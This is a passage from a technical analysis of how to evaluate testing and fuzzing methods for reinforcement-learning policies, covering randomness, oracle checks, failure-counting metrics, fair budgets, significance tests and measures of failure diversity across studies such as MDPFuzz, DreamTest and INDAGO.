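The direction of the changes helps separate these causes. If the policy had stayed the same and only the simulator were random, changes in the two directions should be about equally common. On Humanoid, the two counts differ by 33, which is about what chance would produce among 845 changes. Simulator randomness could therefore explain most of these changes, but so could a policy that improved on some inputs and got worse on others. On Parking, failures became passes more than three times as often as the reverse. Biagiola and Tonella classify Humanoid and DonkeyCar as non-deterministic but not Parking, so the changes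 on Parking probably come from further training or from the random actions. On DonkeyCar, new failures outnumber new passes by 64, nearly three times the difference that chance alone would typically produce, which suggests that the final policy got worse on some tracks.

Xu and colleagues ran each input only once with the final policy, so their data can't show how much randomness affected the outcomes. A second run with the same policy would measure this directly. For example, if 6% of the DonkeyCar outcomes changed between two runs of the final policy, randomness could account for more than half of the original 10%. At about 30 seconds per episode, the second run would take around 43 hours.

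### Random outcomes

When the same input can pass on one run and fail on another, a failure probability describes its result better than a single pass or fail. Biagiola and Tonella ran every Humanoid and DonkeyCar input ten times and counted an input as a failure if the policy failed in more than half of the runs. The table compares the chance that an input counts as a failure under this rule with the chance that it fails in a single run.

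| True failure probability of the input | Counted after one run | Counted after ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.01% |
| 30% | 30% | 5% |
| 50% | 50% | 38% |
| 70% | 70% | 85% |
| 90% | 90% | 99.8% |

Ten runs make the labels much more stable, except near the threshold. With this threshold, however, a car that crashes in 30% of runs will usually pass. This may be acceptable for comparing testing methods, but it would be a poor standard for deciding whether to deploy the car. If a paper publishes the number of failures out of ten for each input, readers can apply a stricter threshold.

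Running each of the 5,000 CARLA inputs nine more times, at 18 seconds per run, would take 225 hours. Repeating only the roughly 360 inputs that failed the first time would take about 16 hours. This shorter procedure removes most one-off failures, but it never reruns an input that passed by luck, so it has a 30% chance of missing an input that fails 70% of the time.

Randomness also makes the validation check less reliable. Suppose an input causes a collision half the time, whichever policy is driving. If each policy is run once, there is a 25% chance that the policy under test collides and the validation policy does not, and the evaluator then wrongly counts a chance collision as a policy failure. The evaluator therefore needs to run both policies repeatedly on the same input.

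He and colleagues adapted DELTA to random environments in a similar way. They run each policy five times from an input and report an issue only if a Mann–Whitney U test, which compares the ranks of the rewards, finds the challenger significantly better (p < 0.05). On a version of Hopper with random wind, DELTA reported 88 issues, compared with 1,739 on the ordinary version. Each input now takes ten episodes instead of two, which alone would explain a fivefold drop. The rest could be due to the stricter rule or to the wind. Even this rule would falsely flag nearly 50 of 1,000 inputs on which the two policies are equally good.

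### Testing the oracle itself

An oracle is a program, so it can have bugs. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) examines an oracle from τ-bench, a benchmark in which language models handle customer requests by changing a database. The oracle compares the model's final database with the one a reference solution would produce. It gets the reference version by resetting the database and running the solution, but it never restores the model's version. This doesn't affect the benchmark's own program, which scores each session only once. Chen's program scored the session again, so it compared the reference solution's result with itself.

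Chen corrected the results of 4,320 sessions by replaying the models' recorded actions on a clean database. The success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from first place to third in the ranking. Qwen3.7-Plus went from 0.3 points behind it to 8.8 points ahead.

To find such errors systematically, Chen wrote eight checks. They require, for example, that a session in which the model does nothing fails, that the reference solution passes, and that scoring a session does not alter its data or depend on the order of scoring. Chen then tested the checks by planting known errors in the oracle, using 21 faulty versions in three settings. The error measurably changed the oracle's behaviour in 57 of the 63 combinations, and the checks detected 54 of these. All three misses involved a version that suppressed its own error messages, so the relevant check had nothing to examine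 and recorded "not applicable". In a separate experiment, no check detected that the oracle accepted a number such as 540 where the correct answer was 54. The detection rate applies only to errors that Chen thought to plant.

The same approach would take little work for a policy test. For the lander, an evaluator could save four episodes: a safe landing, a crash, a drift out of view and a hover until time runs out. The oracle should give the expected result for each episode, no matter how often or in what order it checks them. The evaluator could then delete the rule about drifting out of view and confirm that the oracle's results on the saved episodes change.

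### An order of checks for an evaluator

The order matters because some checks rely on the results of others.

1. **Test the oracle** on saved episodes with known outcomes, then with planted errors. A mistake here would affect every later result.
2. **Measure the randomness** by running a few hundred inputs twice with the same policy. If no outcomes change, single runs are probably enough. Otherwise, choose the number of runs and the threshold before comparing any methods.
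3. **Exclude inputs that break the rules of the task**, such as a track that crosses itself. This requires no simulation.
4. **Run the tests with the final policy**, including any inputs from the training log. Record crashes, time-outs and low rewards separately, so that readers can apply a different oracle later.
5. **Repeat the failures** to remove those that were mostly due to chance. This has to come before the validation check, which would otherwise attribute some of them to the policy.
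6. **Run the validation policies** on the remaining failures and report the shared ones in their own column.
7. **Apply metamorphic or differential tests to the inputs that passed**, if wasteful or inconsistent behaviour matters. Their results need a separate count, since a car that arrives one step late and a car that crashes are not comparable failures.

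## Counting faults under a fair budget

After deciding which failures are valid, an evaluator has to choose how to count them and how long each method may search. Either choice can change which method ranks first. In Kang and colleagues' runs on BipedalWalker, random testing, MDPFuzz and QDFuzz ranked in a different order under each of three metrics.

### Seven discovery metrics

| Metric | What it counts | A method scores well if it |
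|---|---|---|
| Raw failures | Failed episodes within the budget | runs many tests, or repeats inputs already known to fail |
| Failures per test | Failed episodes divided by all episodes | chooses inputs well, however long each choice takes |
| Unique crashes | Failures that differ in starting input or trajectory | runs many tests without repeating one exactly |
| Novel failures | Failures on inputs that match no failure in the training log | moves away from the logged failures, even slightly |
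| Executions to the first failure | Episodes until something fails | chooses well at the start; later results don't matter |
| Area under the discovery curve | Failures, weighted by the time left when the method found them | finds many failures early |
| Mutations per unique crash | Mutations needed to reach each crash | finds failures close to its starting inputs |

The number of executions to the first failure suits a developer who only wants to know whether a policy can fail. Random testing needs an average of 1/p tests to find a failure in a policy with failure rate p, which is 200 tests for the lander and about 71 for the parking policy. The metric is misleading if the average leaves out runs that found no failure. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, several methods found no failure in 50 executions, so a paper should report the number of such runs next to the median.

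The measured time to the first failure may depend on a method's timer. Bartlett and colleagues report a median of 150.53 for INDAGO on Parking and 150.50 on Humanoid, with interquartile ranges of only 0.03 and 0.01. The time needed to find rare failures should vary much more than that, and should differ between two unrelated tasks. INDAGO normally searches for a fixed time per test, so these figures probably reflect that setting. Bartlett and colleagues' own method can stop early when its search stagnates, which may account for much of its reported speed advantage.

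The area under the discovery curve combines the number of failures with their timing. For a budget B and failures found at times tᵢ, it is

area = Σ (B − tᵢ)

Klees and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, compare two fuzzers that each find five crashes in five seconds. One finds them at a steady rate and scores 12.5 crash-seconds, while the other finds all five in the last second and scores 2.5. Because a fuzzer that finds five crashes steadily can also outscore one that finds ten at the very end, they recommend publishing the whole curve of crashes over time.

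The formula works only if every curve runs to the end of the budget. Kang and colleagues write that CureFuzz exhausted its inputs within four hours on MountainCar, where it found 1,045 crashes. Those crashes should count for at least the remaining eight hours, giving an area of at least 8,360 crash-hours. The reported value is 943, so the calculation apparently ended when the fuzzer stopped. Over the full 12 hours, CureFuzz would have ranked above G-Model, which scored 7,246, instead of far below it.

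The number of mutations per unique crash is the hardest of the seven metrics to interpret. On MountainCar, Kang and colleagues report about one mutation per crash for MDPFuzz, but MDPFuzz ran 76 tests for every crash it found. The metric must leave out most of the unsuccessful tests, perhaps by counting only the mutations between a starting input and the crash. For G-Model, they report nearly 1,000 iterations per crash but only about 204 tests per crash. An iteration clearly means something different for the two methods, so the figures can't show which one searches more efficiently.

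### Why unique crashes are not faults

Kang and colleagues treat two crashes as distinct if they have different starting inputs or different trajectories. They give the example of a car that hits the same obstacle from two slightly different positions, once because it misjudged the situation and once because it reacted too slowly. Their rule separates these two flaws, but it also separates crashes with the same cause.

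In MountainCar, only the starting position varies. If one defect makes the policy fail from every position between −0.52 and −0.51, a fuzzer could report thousands of unique crashes from it, because a computer can represent an enormous number of positions in that interval and each leads to a slightly different trajectory. The fuzzer would report more on a faster computer. The updated MDPFuzz found 5,861 unique crashes on MountainCar, which Kang and colleagues' own clustering sorted into only two groups.

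The rule also seems to remove very few failures. In the 12-hour random runs on BipedalWalker, 1.81% of the tests were unique crashes. If many failures had been duplicates, this share should have been clearly lower than the policy's 1.6% failure rate.

In conventional software, Klees and colleagues could measure how much such counts exaggerate. They collected inputs that crashed an old version of the program cxxfilt and reran them on 812 later versions. If an input stopped causing a crash after a repair, they attributed the crash to the bug that the repair fixed. By this method, 57,044 supposedly unique crashes came from nine bugs, one of which accounted for 31,103 of them.

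The exaggeration distorts comparisons because it does not affect all methods equally. One of the two fuzzers in that study found significantly more unique crashes than the other (p = 10⁻¹⁰), but the difference in bugs was not significant (p = 0.066). *SoK* (Schloegel, Bars and colleagues, 2024) examines a case in which the order reversed. The fuzzer MemLock found far more unique crashes than the older AFL on three programs, but it found only three bugs, while AFL found four.

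Policy testers can't easily repeat the cxxfilt experiment, because a policy has no history of separate repairs. Retraining changes many weights at once and may fix several defects or create new ones. The closest substitute is to plant defects with known triggers. Without them, a count of unique crashes measures how quickly a method produces failing episodes, which is useful to someone who needs training data, but not how many faults it has found.

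### Three rankings on BipedalWalker

| Method | Tests in 12 hours | Unique crashes | Share of tests | Area in crash-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz (updated) | 359,301 | 11,945 | 3.32% | 77,815 |
| Random testing | 444,764 | 8,026 | 1.81% | 48,439 |
| QDFuzz | 131,919 | 7,330 | 5.56% | 54,275 |
| G-Model | 100,906 | 1,050 | 1.04% | 6,627 |
| CureFuzz | 87,379 | 1,000 | 1.14% | 1,474 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 7,413 | 97 | 1.32% | 119 |

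The top three methods by number of crashes are MDPFuzz, random testing and QDFuzz, in that order. QDFuzz ranks first by share of tests that crashed, followed by MDPFuzz and random testing. MDPFuzz ranks first by area, but QDFuzz places ahead of random testing because it found more of its crashes early.

The crash count matters to a tester who has this machine for 12 hours and a simulator this fast. The share of tests matters when each test takes a lot of work, for instance because someone has to put a real robot back on its feet. The area matters to a tester who may have to stop early. All three rankings are valid, but publishing only one assumes that every reader is in the same situation.

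Kang and colleagues attribute MDPFuzz's success largely to its speed. The table shows that this is true of its lead over QDFuzz. MDPFuzz ran 2.7 times as many tests, which more than made up for its lower share of crashes. But random testing was faster than MDPFuzz, which ran 19% fewer tests and still found 49% more crashes, so its lead over random testing must come from better inputs.

A rough calculation shows how much the ranking depends on the simulator. Random testing took about 0.10 seconds per test. MDPFuzz took 0.02 seconds longer and QDFuzz 0.23 seconds longer, presumably to choose their inputs. If each episode took s seconds and the shares of crashes stayed the same, the crashes per second would be

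MDPFuzz: 0.0332 / (s + 0.02)  QDFuzz: 0.0556 / (s + 0.23)

The two are equal at about s = 0.28, so on a simulator three times as slow, QDFuzz would find more crashes than MDPFuzz in the same time. This is only an illustration, because the share of tests that crash changes from task to task. CARLA is far slower still, but MDPFuzz finds more crashes there and also has the higher share, at 15.2% of its tests compared with 9.0% for QDFuzz.

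On MountainCar, the top three methods found similar numbers of crashes, with MDPFuzz at 5,861, random testing at 5,731 and QDFuzz at 5,455. The gap of 130 between MDPFuzz and random testing is about 1.6 standard errors, so five runs are weak evidence of any difference. Every fuzzer except MDPFuzz found fewer crashes than random testing in 12 hours, but QDFuzz, CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz found more per test. On BipedalWalker, G-Model, CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz found fewer crashes per test than random testing, so their slow calculations can't be the only reason for their low counts.

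The BipedalWalker results are less certain because CureFuzz found exactly 1,000 crashes in every run, which is also the number of starting inputs. It discards inputs aggressively, so it may stop using each one after its first crash. If so, the evaluators capped its result by choosing 1,000 starting inputs, and 2,000 inputs might have produced 2,000 crashes.

In the same article, Kang and colleagues report a second set of crash counts, taken before they retrained the policy and again from 12 hours of fuzzing: 8,952 for MDPFuzz, 4,399 for random testing and 2,418 for QDFuzz. Random testing's count varied by only 0.9% between the original five runs, so its drop from 8,026 to 4,399 is too large to be chance. They do not explain the difference. The top three methods rank the same in both sets, but QDFuzz falls from 91% of random testing's count to 55%, so the sizes of the gaps deserve less confidence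 than the order.

### DreamTest and the 50-execution budget

Xu and colleagues designed DreamTest for the opposite situation, in which a tester can afford very few executions. Its predictions come from a world model, a network trained on the episodes in the policy's training log. For a new test input, the model predicts the policy's actions and their effects one step at a time. At each step t it also estimates dₜ, the probability that the episode ends there, and fₜ, the probability that this ending would be a failure. The predicted risk of the input c is

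s(c) = (1/K) Σₖ Σₜ Sₜ₋₁ · dₜ · fₜ

where K is the number of simulated episodes and Sₜ₋₁ is the probability that the episode has lasted until step t. Suppose an episode can end at three steps, with d = 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and f = 0.2, 0.8 and 0.6. It ends at these steps with probabilities 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45, so its score is 0.02 + 0.36 + 0.27 = 0.65.

A search algorithm then looks for inputs with high scores. Ranking draws 3,000 random candidates and keeps those with the highest scores. A genetic algorithm starts from failures in the training log and mutates them. Hill climbing also starts from logged failures but follows the gradient of the score. Each method proposed 50 inputs, and the simulator ran each input once. Xu and colleagues repeated the procedure ten times. They also combined the same search algorithms with five simpler predictors that use only the configuration. The table shows the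 average number of novel failures.

| Method | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten DreamTest models, ranking | 6.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| Ten DreamTest models, genetic algorithm | 10.1 | 21.4 | 3.8 |
| Ten DreamTest models, hill climbing | 14.5 | 19.9 | 4.7 |
| Best result with ten models of another type | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| Best result with one DreamTest model | 10.2 | 12.7 | 7.7 |
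| Best result with one model of another type | 5.4 | 11.7 | 6.3 |
| Best result without DreamTest or these predictors | 5.7 | 4.0 | 0.7 |

The 5.7 in the last row is for the extension of INDAGO by Bartlett and colleagues, which has its own predictor and ran only on Parking. MDPFuzz found fewer than one novel failure on Parking and on DonkeyCar, with or without coverage guidance.

DreamTest's advantage depends on the search algorithm. On Parking, the genetic algorithm found slightly more failures with INDAGO's type of predictor (11.2) than with DreamTest (10.1). The main comparison picks the best of several combinations for each method after seeing the results, which tends to inflate both numbers. Choosing the search algorithm on a few separate runs would avoid this.

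### Replays of known failures

The DonkeyCar results show why Xu and colleagues count only novel failures. With DreamTest, the genetic algorithm produced an average of 36.8 failures in 50 executions, but 33.0 of them were exact copies of tracks that had already failed in the training log, leaving 3.8 novel ones. Ranking, which starts from random candidates, found 12.2 novel failures.

Xu and colleagues suggest that DreamTest was too accurate for this search, scoring the area around a known failure so highly that the genetic algorithm tended to stay there. Less accurate predictors gave noisier scores, which may have helped the search move to other areas. Two of them found more novel failures than DreamTest with the same algorithm.

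A tester could get a similar raw count without any search, just by replaying logged failures. About 62% of the failures in the DonkeyCar log recur with the final policy, so replaying 50 of them should produce about 31 failures. A method that starts from logged failures therefore needs replay as a baseline, and the evaluator needs to remove copies of logged failures before counting its discoveries.

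The novelty rule removes little more than exact copies. Two inputs match only if every number is the same after rounding to four decimal places, so changing one number by 0.001 makes an old failure count as novel. The rule also compares new failures only with the log, not with other failures from the same run. Counting novel failures is stricter than counting raw failures, but it can still count a single defect many times.

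### Why MDPFuzz wins one study and loses the other

MDPFuzz found the most crashes in all three of Kang and colleagues' environments, but it did no better than random testing on Parking in Xu and colleagues' study. Several differences between the studies could explain this.

The budget is the most likely explanation. MDPFuzz ran 50 tests on Parking and more than 7,000 times as many on BipedalWalker. At its average rate over the 12-hour BipedalWalker run, 50 tests would have produced only 1.7 crashes, and MDPFuzz would also need time to reach that rate. In the MDPFuzz replication, the fuzzers sampled 1,000 random inputs before the first mutation, and the sensitivity calculation requires a second episode for each input. Under that procedure, 50 executions would cover 25 starting inputs and no mutations.

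Failure rates also differ between environments. The parking policy fails on 1.4% of the logged inputs, so 50 random tests should find about 0.7 failures on average and will find none about half the time. A fuzzer has very little to learn from in such a run. On CARLA, 15.2% of MDPFuzz's tests ended in crashes, so at that average rate it might find seven or eight in 50 tests.

The novelty rule can't explain why MDPFuzz came out behind. MDPFuzz starts from random inputs, which are very unlikely to match a logged failure to four decimal places in all 24 dimensions. The rule lowers the scores of methods that start from the log, so MDPFuzz would have been even further behind without it.

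The training log probably explains much of DreamTest's lead. For Parking, the log contains 5,099 episodes, of which 132 failed. Using these episodes takes no simulator time if a developer has already saved them. But if a tester had to run them first, the fair comparison would be with 5,149 random tests, which would find roughly 50 to 70 failures, compared with DreamTest's 14.5.

The two results are therefore compatible. DreamTest is a good choice when executions are scarce and a training log exists, while MDPFuzz is better suited to fast simulators. Nobody has yet shown at what budget one overtakes the other. An evaluator could find out by running both on Parking with budgets of 50, 500, 5,000 and 50,000 executions.

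### Rules for a fair comparison

Every comparison should include random testing as a baseline. In the 12-hour study it came second on two of the three tasks, ahead of four published fuzzers. Comparisons should also include a version of the new method without its new component, as the MDPFuzz replication showed. Missing baselines are a problem in conventional fuzzing too. Schloegel and colleagues reviewed 150 papers and found that 30 left out at least one relevant competitor, and four left out the tool they had built on.

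**Tuning.** Kang and colleagues used the settings recommended by each method's developers, which is easy to reproduce but favours methods that had been tuned on similar tasks. Xu and colleagues instead gave every predictor 60 trials with different settings. This is fairer, though the trials don't all take the same time. A DreamTest model takes about 20 minutes to train on Parking, so 60 full training runs would take about 20 hours, compared with less than 10 hours for INDAGO's type of predictor. A paper should report the number of trials, their total time and any manual work, such as choosing the behaviour measurements for QDFuzz.

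Tuning runs need to be separate from the final ones. *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing* (2023) recommends separate validation data for fuzzers based on machine learning, because results on the data used for tuning are too optimistic. For policy testing, held-out policies would serve this purpose.

In four of the papers that Schloegel and colleagues reviewed, the new fuzzer had extra time to analyse the program or prepare its inputs before the clock started. DreamTest raises the same issue because training ten models one after another takes about 10 hours for DonkeyCar. At 30 seconds per episode, a tester could run 1,200 episodes in that time. The best method without a predictor found 0.7 failures per 50 executions, so at that rate it would find about 17, compared with 12.2 for DreamTest.

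Preparation is worthwhile if the tester can reuse the models. A second DonkeyCar run with ranking, for example, takes only about half an hour. Papers should report results with and without preparation time, and state how often a tester would have to repeat the preparation. With DreamTest, testers need new models for each new policy.

All methods should run on the same machine with the same number of processor cores. Bartlett and colleagues ran some of their self-driving car experiments on a second computer, which was considerably faster even though its specifications looked weaker. They note that the other results stayed consistent, but their running times for that task are hard to compare. Graphics processors also make comparison harder, because they speed up methods with large neural networks but do little for random testing. A paper could report the cost of each machine as well as the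 hours it ran.

The amount of testing that fits into a time limit depends on the hardware, while a limit on executions ignores how long each method spends computing. Schloegel and colleagues class one paper's comparison as unfair because it gave every fuzzer the same number of executions, which favored slow fuzzers. Both limits are useful for policy testing, since a tester with a physical robot cares more about executions. The easiest solution is to run each method until it has reached both limits, log the time of every episode, and plot the faults found against hours and, separately, against executions.

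The runs also need to be long enough. Klees and colleagues compared two fuzzers, AFL and AFLFast, on a program called nm. After six hours, AFLFast led with a median of 4 crashes to AFL's 0, but after 24 hours, AFL led by 14 to 8. Both differences were statistically significant, so repeating the six-hour experiment more times would only have made the wrong conclusion about the longer run look more certain.

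### How many runs are enough

Because fuzzers make random choices, one may outperform another in a single run by luck. Researchers therefore repeat the runs and use a statistical test to calculate a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the methods were equally good. By convention, a result is significant if p is below 0.05.

Kang and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares pairs of runs. It ranks the pairs by the size of the difference between the two methods, then adds up the ranks in favour of each method. Five pairs have 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns of wins and losses, all equally likely if the methods are equally good. The most extreme result, one method winning all five, accounts for two of these patterns. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/32 = 0.0625, so the exact test cannot give a significant result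 at the 0.05 level with five pairs.

The Mann–Whitney U test does not need paired runs. It ranks all the runs of both methods together, which allows more possible arrangements than a paired test and so a lower minimum p-value.

| Runs per method | Smallest p, signed-rank test | Smallest p, Mann–Whitney U test |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.00001 |

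Pairing two runs makes sense if they share something, such as the same starting inputs. Xu and colleagues paired ten runs by data split or random seed, so their p-values could go as low as 0.002. If the runs share nothing, the Mann–Whitney test is better, and five runs can be enough when the difference is very clear.

Kang and colleagues report significant differences despite having only five runs per environment. They place the methods in groups from a to e, with MDPFuzz alone in group a for unique crashes. Each method has one letter per metric for all three environments, so they must have combined the environments, but they do not explain how. If they pooled the runs, each comparison had 15 pairs and a minimum p of about 0.00006. Their software may also have replaced the exact test with an approximation that can give p = 0.043 for five pairs.

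If the test pooled the environments and ranked the raw differences, those from BipedalWalker would often rank highest, because they are in the thousands while those from CARLA are mostly in the hundreds or less. A method could then win all five BipedalWalker runs, lose four of the other ten and still reach p ≈ 0.03. MDPFuzz's place in group a is therefore good evidence that it did better overall, but not in each environment. Its narrow lead on MountainCar needs separate evidence. A shared framework should require a separate test for each environment, and any pooled test should first put the counts on a common scale.

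The number of runs should depend on how much the results vary. On CARLA, MDPFuzz averaged 291 crashes and QDFuzz 195, with standard deviations of about 160 and 133. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, an evaluator would need about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (160² + 133²) / 96² ≈ 37

runs per method. At 12 hours each, that is 444 hours, or more than 18 days on one machine. On BipedalWalker, where the results vary much less, ten runs would be plenty for most comparisons. *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing* proposes 30 runs for fuzzers based on machine learning, and Schloegel and colleagues recommend at least ten. Policy testers could follow the higher figure on small tasks, but on CARLA they may have to accept wide error margins and publish them.

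Planted defects require a different statistical test, because each run either finds the defect or misses it. *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021) recommends Fisher's exact test for such results. If one method finds the defect in all five runs and another finds it in only one of five, p is about 0.048.

### Effect sizes and multiple comparisons

A p-value does not show how large a difference is, so researchers also report an effect size. Bartlett and colleagues used the Vargha–Delaney measure, the probability that a random run of method X beats a random run of method Y, with ties counting as half:

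Â₁₂ = P(X > Y) + ½ P(X = Y)

A value of 0.5 means the methods are equally good, and 1 means X always wins. The measure works well for skewed data but ignores the size of each win. A method scores 1 if it finds 11 failures in every run against 10, and also if it finds 1,000 against 10. The rank-biserial correlation used by Kang and colleagues has a similar limit. They classify the difference between MDPFuzz and random testing as large, but the difference in crashes is 2% on MountainCar, 49% on BipedalWalker and 85% on CARLA. A tester choosing between methods would need these percentages, with a confidence interval for each.

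Comparing many methods also makes false positives more likely. Six methods form 15 pairs. If all six were equally good and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 0.05 level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. With three environments and five metrics, the number of tests rises to 225, and about 11 would be significant by chance.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which makes false positives unlikely but can hide real differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which Kang and colleagues used, is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one no greater than 0.05 × k/m, where k is its position and m is the number of tests. That result and all those before it count as significant. The procedure allows some false positives but limits their expected share of the significant results.

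The choice of correction for multiple comparisons affects DreamTest's main result. Xu and colleagues report p-values of 0.005 for DonkeyCar, 0.019 for Parking and 0.10 for Humanoid, and compare each with 0.05. Under Bonferroni, the threshold for three tests is 0.017, so only DonkeyCar remains significant. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, the thresholds are 0.017, 0.033 and 0.05, so DonkeyCar and Parking both remain significant. Both could lose significance if the correction covered all the comparisons in the paper's results. Evaluators should therefore choose the main metric, the budget and the set of comparisons before the first run, and label everything else as exploratory.

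## Measuring how varied the faults are and whether variety helps repair

Even with a fair count of failures, a tester doesn't know how many defects a method has found. The second metric that Mazouni and Gotlieb proposed, fault distribution, could help. Other researchers have measured it by grouping similar failures and counting the groups.

### Clusters, entropy and cells

A tester can group failures by their inputs or by the policy's behaviour. For a lander, grouping by input puts together failures that start from similar pushes, while grouping by behaviour puts together failures in which the craft tips over on the same side of the pad, even if the pushes were quite different.

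When Biagiola and Tonella evaluated INDAGO, they measured how varied the failures were in both inputs and trajectories. They grouped the failing inputs from all the compared methods into k clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each item to the nearest of k centres and moves the centres until the groups stop changing. They then did the same with the trajectories of the failed episodes. A trajectory is the car's position over time on Parking and DonkeyCar, and the robot's height on Humanoid.

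If E is the set of failures that one method found, and gₖ(e) is the cluster that contains failure e, the number of clusters the method covers is

Nₖ(E) = |{gₖ(e) : e ∈ E}|

The algorithm needs to know k in advance. Biagiola and Tonella chose it with the silhouette score, which compares a failure's average distance a to the other members of its cluster with its average distance b to the members of the nearest other cluster:

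silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A score near 1 means the clusters are compact and far apart. Biagiola and Tonella started with two clusters and accepted a larger number only if it raised the score by at least 20% over the best so far. This keeps small random improvements from adding clusters.

The number of clusters ignores how evenly the failures are spread. A method with 97 failures in one cluster and one in each of three others covers four clusters, and so does a method with 25 in each. Entropy separates the two cases. If pᵢ is the share of a method's failures in cluster i, the normalised entropy is

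H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log k

The score is 0 if all the failures fall into one cluster and 1 if they are spread evenly over all k clusters. In the example, the first method scores 0.12 and the second scores 1.

Counting cells avoids the clustering algorithm altogether. The tester chooses two measurements of the policy's behaviour, divides their ranges into a grid and counts the cells that contain at least one failure. With b(e) for the measurements of failure e, the count is

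cells(E) = |{cell(b(e)) : e ∈ E}|

The grid is fixed before the search begins, so adding another method to the comparison doesn't change the other methods' scores. However, the result is only as meaningful as the two measurements.

### Searching for variety with a grid

Mazouni and colleagues use such a grid to guide the search as well as to measure its results. They adapted MAP-Elites, a standard quality-diversity algorithm, to policy testing. It works with a grid of 50 by 50 cells, called an archive:

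1. It runs 1,000 random test inputs and places each one in the cell that matches the policy's behaviour.
2. It selects an input from the archive and mutates it.
3. It runs the policy from the mutated input and records the total reward, the behaviour and the oracle's result.
4. It stores the input if its cell is empty or if the policy earned less reward than from the input already there.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out. The tester then picks out the stored inputs that failed.

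The archive compares inputs by reward because a pass/fail result doesn't show how close the policy came to failing. This means a successful episode with a very low reward could replace a failed one in its cell.

Mazouni and colleagues also tried Novelty Search, which ignores the reward and favours inputs that lead to behaviour most unlike earlier behaviour. They compared both algorithms with MDPFuzz and random testing on three use cases, with 5,000 tests per run and ten random seeds. The results in the table are relative to random testing.

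| | Lunar Lander | Bipedal Walker | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| First behaviour measurement | Horizontal position when the craft first touches the ground | Average position relative to the goal | Actions taken to pick up the passenger |
| Second behaviour measurement | Vertical velocity at that moment | Average angle of the body | Actions taken to drop the passenger off |
| Failures, MAP-Elites | up to +206% | +30% | up to +12% |
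| Failures, Novelty Search | up to +152% | +56% | −23% |
| Failures, MDPFuzz | No difference | +17% | −27% |
| Cells with a failure, MAP-Elites | +189% | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Cells with a failure, Novelty Search | +138% | No clear difference | No clear difference |

MAP-Elites found more failures than random testing on all three tasks, so looking for variety did not reduce its total. Novelty Search was less reliable. On Bipedal Walker, Mazouni and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other pairs of measurements, which included the force on the joints and how often both legs leave the ground. Depending on the pair, Novelty Search found from about 20% fewer failures than random testing to 90% more, while MAP-Elites found 11.5% to 30% more.

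The evidence for greater variety is weaker. On Lunar Lander, MAP-Elites found about 3.1 times as many failures as random testing, and those failures filled about 2.9 times as many cells. At a failure rate of 0.5%, that would be roughly 75 failures against 25. With so few failures spread over 2,500 cells, many cells that contained a failure probably contained only one, so counting cells would be almost the same as counting failures. On Bipedal Walker, finding 30% more failures did not clearly increase the number of cells filled.

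MAP-Elites tries to fill the same grid that is used to measure its success, so Mazouni and colleagues added an independent measure, the average distance from each final state to its three nearest neighbours. On Lunar Lander, the final states of failed episodes were up to 30% closer together with the quality-diversity methods than with random testing. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the craft first touches down in many different places but later hits the same edge of the terrain.

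A simpler possible explanation is that points lie closer together when there are more of them. If n points are scattered over a flat area, the distance between neighbours shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so 3.1 times as many points would be about 43% closer. A drop of 30% is therefore not evidence of reduced variety. On Taxi, MDPFuzz found 27% fewer failures, and their final states were up to 50% farther apart. By the same formula, having fewer failures would increase the distance by only about 17%, so some of the increase may reflect greater variety.

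Cell counts and cluster counts tend to rise with the number of failures, while neighbour distances tend to fall. Evaluators could correct for both effects by drawing the same number of failures at random from each method's results, computing the measure on these samples and averaging over many draws. Ecologists use this technique, called rarefaction, to compare the number of species in samples of different sizes.

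### What INDAGO and INDAGO-Nexus found

Biagiola and Tonella report that INDAGO's failing inputs were about 77% more diverse than those of an earlier sampling method, and the resulting behaviours were 74% more diverse. INDAGO also found 50% more failures, which may account for part of the increase in diversity.

Bartlett and colleagues' extension of INDAGO, INDAGO-Nexus, provides better evidence because on one task it found more kinds of failure despite finding fewer failures. It searches for inputs that have a high predicted chance of failure and are far from earlier tests. Usually no single input is best on both goals, so the search produces a set of compromises. The tool then selects either the input with the highest predicted chance of failure or the "knee point", the best trade-off between the two goals.

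The table gives medians over 50 runs, first for INDAGO and then for INDAGO-Nexus with knee-point selection. The entropies appear to be percentages of the maximum.

| | Parking | Humanoid | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 14.5 → 10 | 2 → 1 | – |
| Trajectory clusters | 5 → 7 | 1 → 1 | 3 → 5.5 |
| Input entropy | 0 → 64 | 29 → 0 | 62 → 57 |
| Trajectory entropy | 49 → 62 | 0 → 0 | 34 → 72 |

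Bartlett and colleagues report up to 83% more "unique failures", by which they mean clusters of trajectories. On the self-driving car, the number of clusters rose from 3 to 5.5. This definition is stricter than that of Kang and colleagues, who count crashes as unique if their starting inputs differ at all.

Parking is the most convincing case because INDAGO-Nexus covered more clusters with about a third fewer failures, so its wider coverage cannot be explained by finding more failures. INDAGO's input entropy of 0 means that all the failing inputs fell into a single cluster in at least half of its runs. Its failures still covered a median of five trajectory clusters, so very similar inputs can lead to quite different behaviour.

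The results on the other two tasks are less clear. On the self-driving car, the trajectories became more varied but the inputs did not, although the article's summary says that both did. The number of clusters also differed greatly between runs, with a median of 5.5 and an interquartile range of 6. On Humanoid, a typical run of INDAGO-Nexus found only one failure, and the entropy of a single failure is always 0.

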